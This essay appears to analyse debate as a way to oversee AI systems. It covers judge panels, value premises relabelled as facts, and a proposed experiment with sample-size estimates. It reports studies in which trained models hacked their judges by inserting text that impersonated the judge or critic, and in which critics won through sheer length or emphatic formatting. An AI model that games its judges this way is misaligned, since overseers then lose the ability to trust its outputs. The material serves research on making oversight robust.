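Voting works well when most judges are right, but most may overlook a value premise presented as a fact. Suppose each of seven judges independently has a 40% chance of noticing one. A majority will notice it only 29% of the time, less often than a single judge would. At least one of the seven will notice it 97% of the time. But if each judge also has a 10% chance of objecting to an honest premise, at least one will do so 52% of the time. A panel should therefore examine a premise whenever one member objects to it, and vote only afterward.

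Weighting votes by confidence is also risky. In the study of human decisions, judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, but the most confident judges of the detective debates were right less than half the time. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists confidence weighting, pooled judgments and discussion as open questions. It assumes that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory, which may not be true when the output depends on a disputed value.

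In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had language models debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, which have no agreed answer. When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 tended to adopt verdicts it had already heard. The debates had no separate judge, but members of a panel of value judges could be swayed by each other in the same way, so each should write down an exchange rate before hearing anyone else's.

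### Debaters that train against a judge

The debaters in these experiments followed instructions. Training can also produce tricks that nobody asked for.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult math problems. A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, judged its solutions. In one setup the model only wrote solutions, and in the other it also played a critic, whose reward rose when the judge rejected a solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them in these setups only to measure the results.

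When the model worked alone, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the model alone and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

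This success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored long text. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced, although at 150 the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors, unless developers restrict the debaters.

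Word limits can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They would especially hurt Debater B, who needs several sentences to explain the value premise hidden in "not safe enough."

Rewards affected the critic's behavior much more than instructions did. The critic learned to nitpick even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, just as it did when told to argue against the solution. Telling debaters to tag their claims honestly would probably fail too, unless false tags reduced their reward. A critic trained to lead the judge to the true verdict improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to identify wrong solutions itself. A debater might likewise recognize a value premise and still fail to convince the judge.

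*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how quickly small models learn to fool a judge. The models solved school math problems without an opponent, in 12 combinations of model and judge. Wang counted the training steps until the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. This took an average of 13 to 49 steps, depending on the combination. Each step used 64 answers, so the models needed roughly 800 to 3,100 attempts.

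In one combination, the judge's approval rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less. But judges of similar size from different developers varied widely, so a developer can't rely on size alone.

A classifier or tag judge that isn't updated during training gives debaters the same opportunity. It might catch 80% of relabeled premises at first and far fewer after a few thousand practice debates. Developers could detect the decline by comparing its flags with those of human readers and a second classifier, both kept out of training. Kenton and colleagues warn that the problem may be worse for value judgments, because a model judge has no objective answer to help it tell sound reasoning from persuasive argument.

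### An experiment with relabeled premises

An experiment could test relabeling directly.

1. Researchers write debates about 40 decisions that, like the triage decision, depend on a disputed value. Both sides accept the same measurements.
2. They prepare three versions of each debate. In the first, both debaters present their value premises as values. In the second, A presents its premise as a fact, and in the third, B does.
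3. Each judge reads one debate, either without help or with one mechanism, such as claim tags or an evidence question.
4. The judge gives a verdict and marks any sentence that presents a value judgment as a fact. The researchers also record any objections the mechanism raised.

In the honest version of the triage debate, Debater A could say, "In my judgment, one missed patient is no worse than 20 false alarms." The relabeled version would replace "In my judgment" with "The trial shows that". Both sentences state the same weight, so any difference in verdicts would come from the label. A second experiment could leave the weight implicit in the phrase "not safe enough", which is more realistic but gives the judge less information.

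The relabeled versions show how many planted premises each mechanism detects, and the honest versions show how often it produces mistaken objections. Comparing the second and third versions shows how much relabeling changes the verdict.

There is no correct verdict, but the researchers can compare each verdict with the judge's own values. A week before the debate, they could ask each judge, among unrelated questions, how many false alarms are as bad as one missed patient. A judge who answered 50 should favor the tool, and one who answered 10 should favor the nurses. Some judges will change their minds for good reasons, and the researchers can use the honest debates to see how many. If more judges contradict their earlier answers when a value premise is relabeled as a fact than in the honest debates, the label has probably misled some of them.

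The detective experiment suggests three precautions. The researchers should select honest and relabeled speeches in the same way, test versions in which the opponent can read and answer the relabeled premise, and run each debate in both speaking orders. Judges of the detective debates were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But each story used only one order, so the difference may only reflect that two of the stories were easier.

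The number of judges per group depends on the size of the effect:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of judges who choose side A in two groups, and *d* is the difference between them. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table assumes that relabeling has the same 8.6-point effect as the manipulations in the detective debates, helps both sides equally, and leaves the shares near 50%.

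| Question | Groups | Difference to detect | Judges per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does relabeling by one side change verdicts compared with an honest debate? | 2 | 8.6 points | About 530 |
| Do verdicts differ when A relabels and when B does? | 2 | 17.2 points | About 130 |
| Does a mechanism remove the whole shift? | 4 | 17.2 points | About 260 |
| Does a mechanism halve the shift? | 4 | 8.6 points | About 1,040 |

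The second comparison needs far fewer judges than the first because relabeling by A and relabeling by B move the verdict in opposite directions, which doubles the difference. Testing a mechanism takes four groups because researchers need to test each relabeled version with and without the mechanism.

Six mechanisms could share the same two comparison groups of judges who get no help, for a total of 14 groups. Detecting mechanisms that remove the whole shift would take about 3,640 judges, and detecting ones that halve it would take about 14,560. At the detective study's base payment of $4.50 per judge, this would cost about $16,000 or $66,000. Counting false alarms would take seven more groups to judge honest debates.

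Differences in detection may take fewer judges to measure. About 95 judges per group would be enough to distinguish a mechanism that catches 60% of relabeled premises from one that catches 40%. But catching a premise is useful only if it improves the verdict, and a mechanism can also make verdicts worse, as a few fact checks did in the experiment with fictional worlds. The researchers should therefore measure both detection and the quality of verdicts, and record the extra time each mechanism takes.

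The last of the four standards for a countermeasure is that it still works after debaters adapt. To test this, the researchers would train a debater against each mechanism and repeat the experiment with new judges. A mechanism that catches 60% of relabeled premises before this training and 50% afterward would be more useful than one whose catch rate falls from 80% to 30%.
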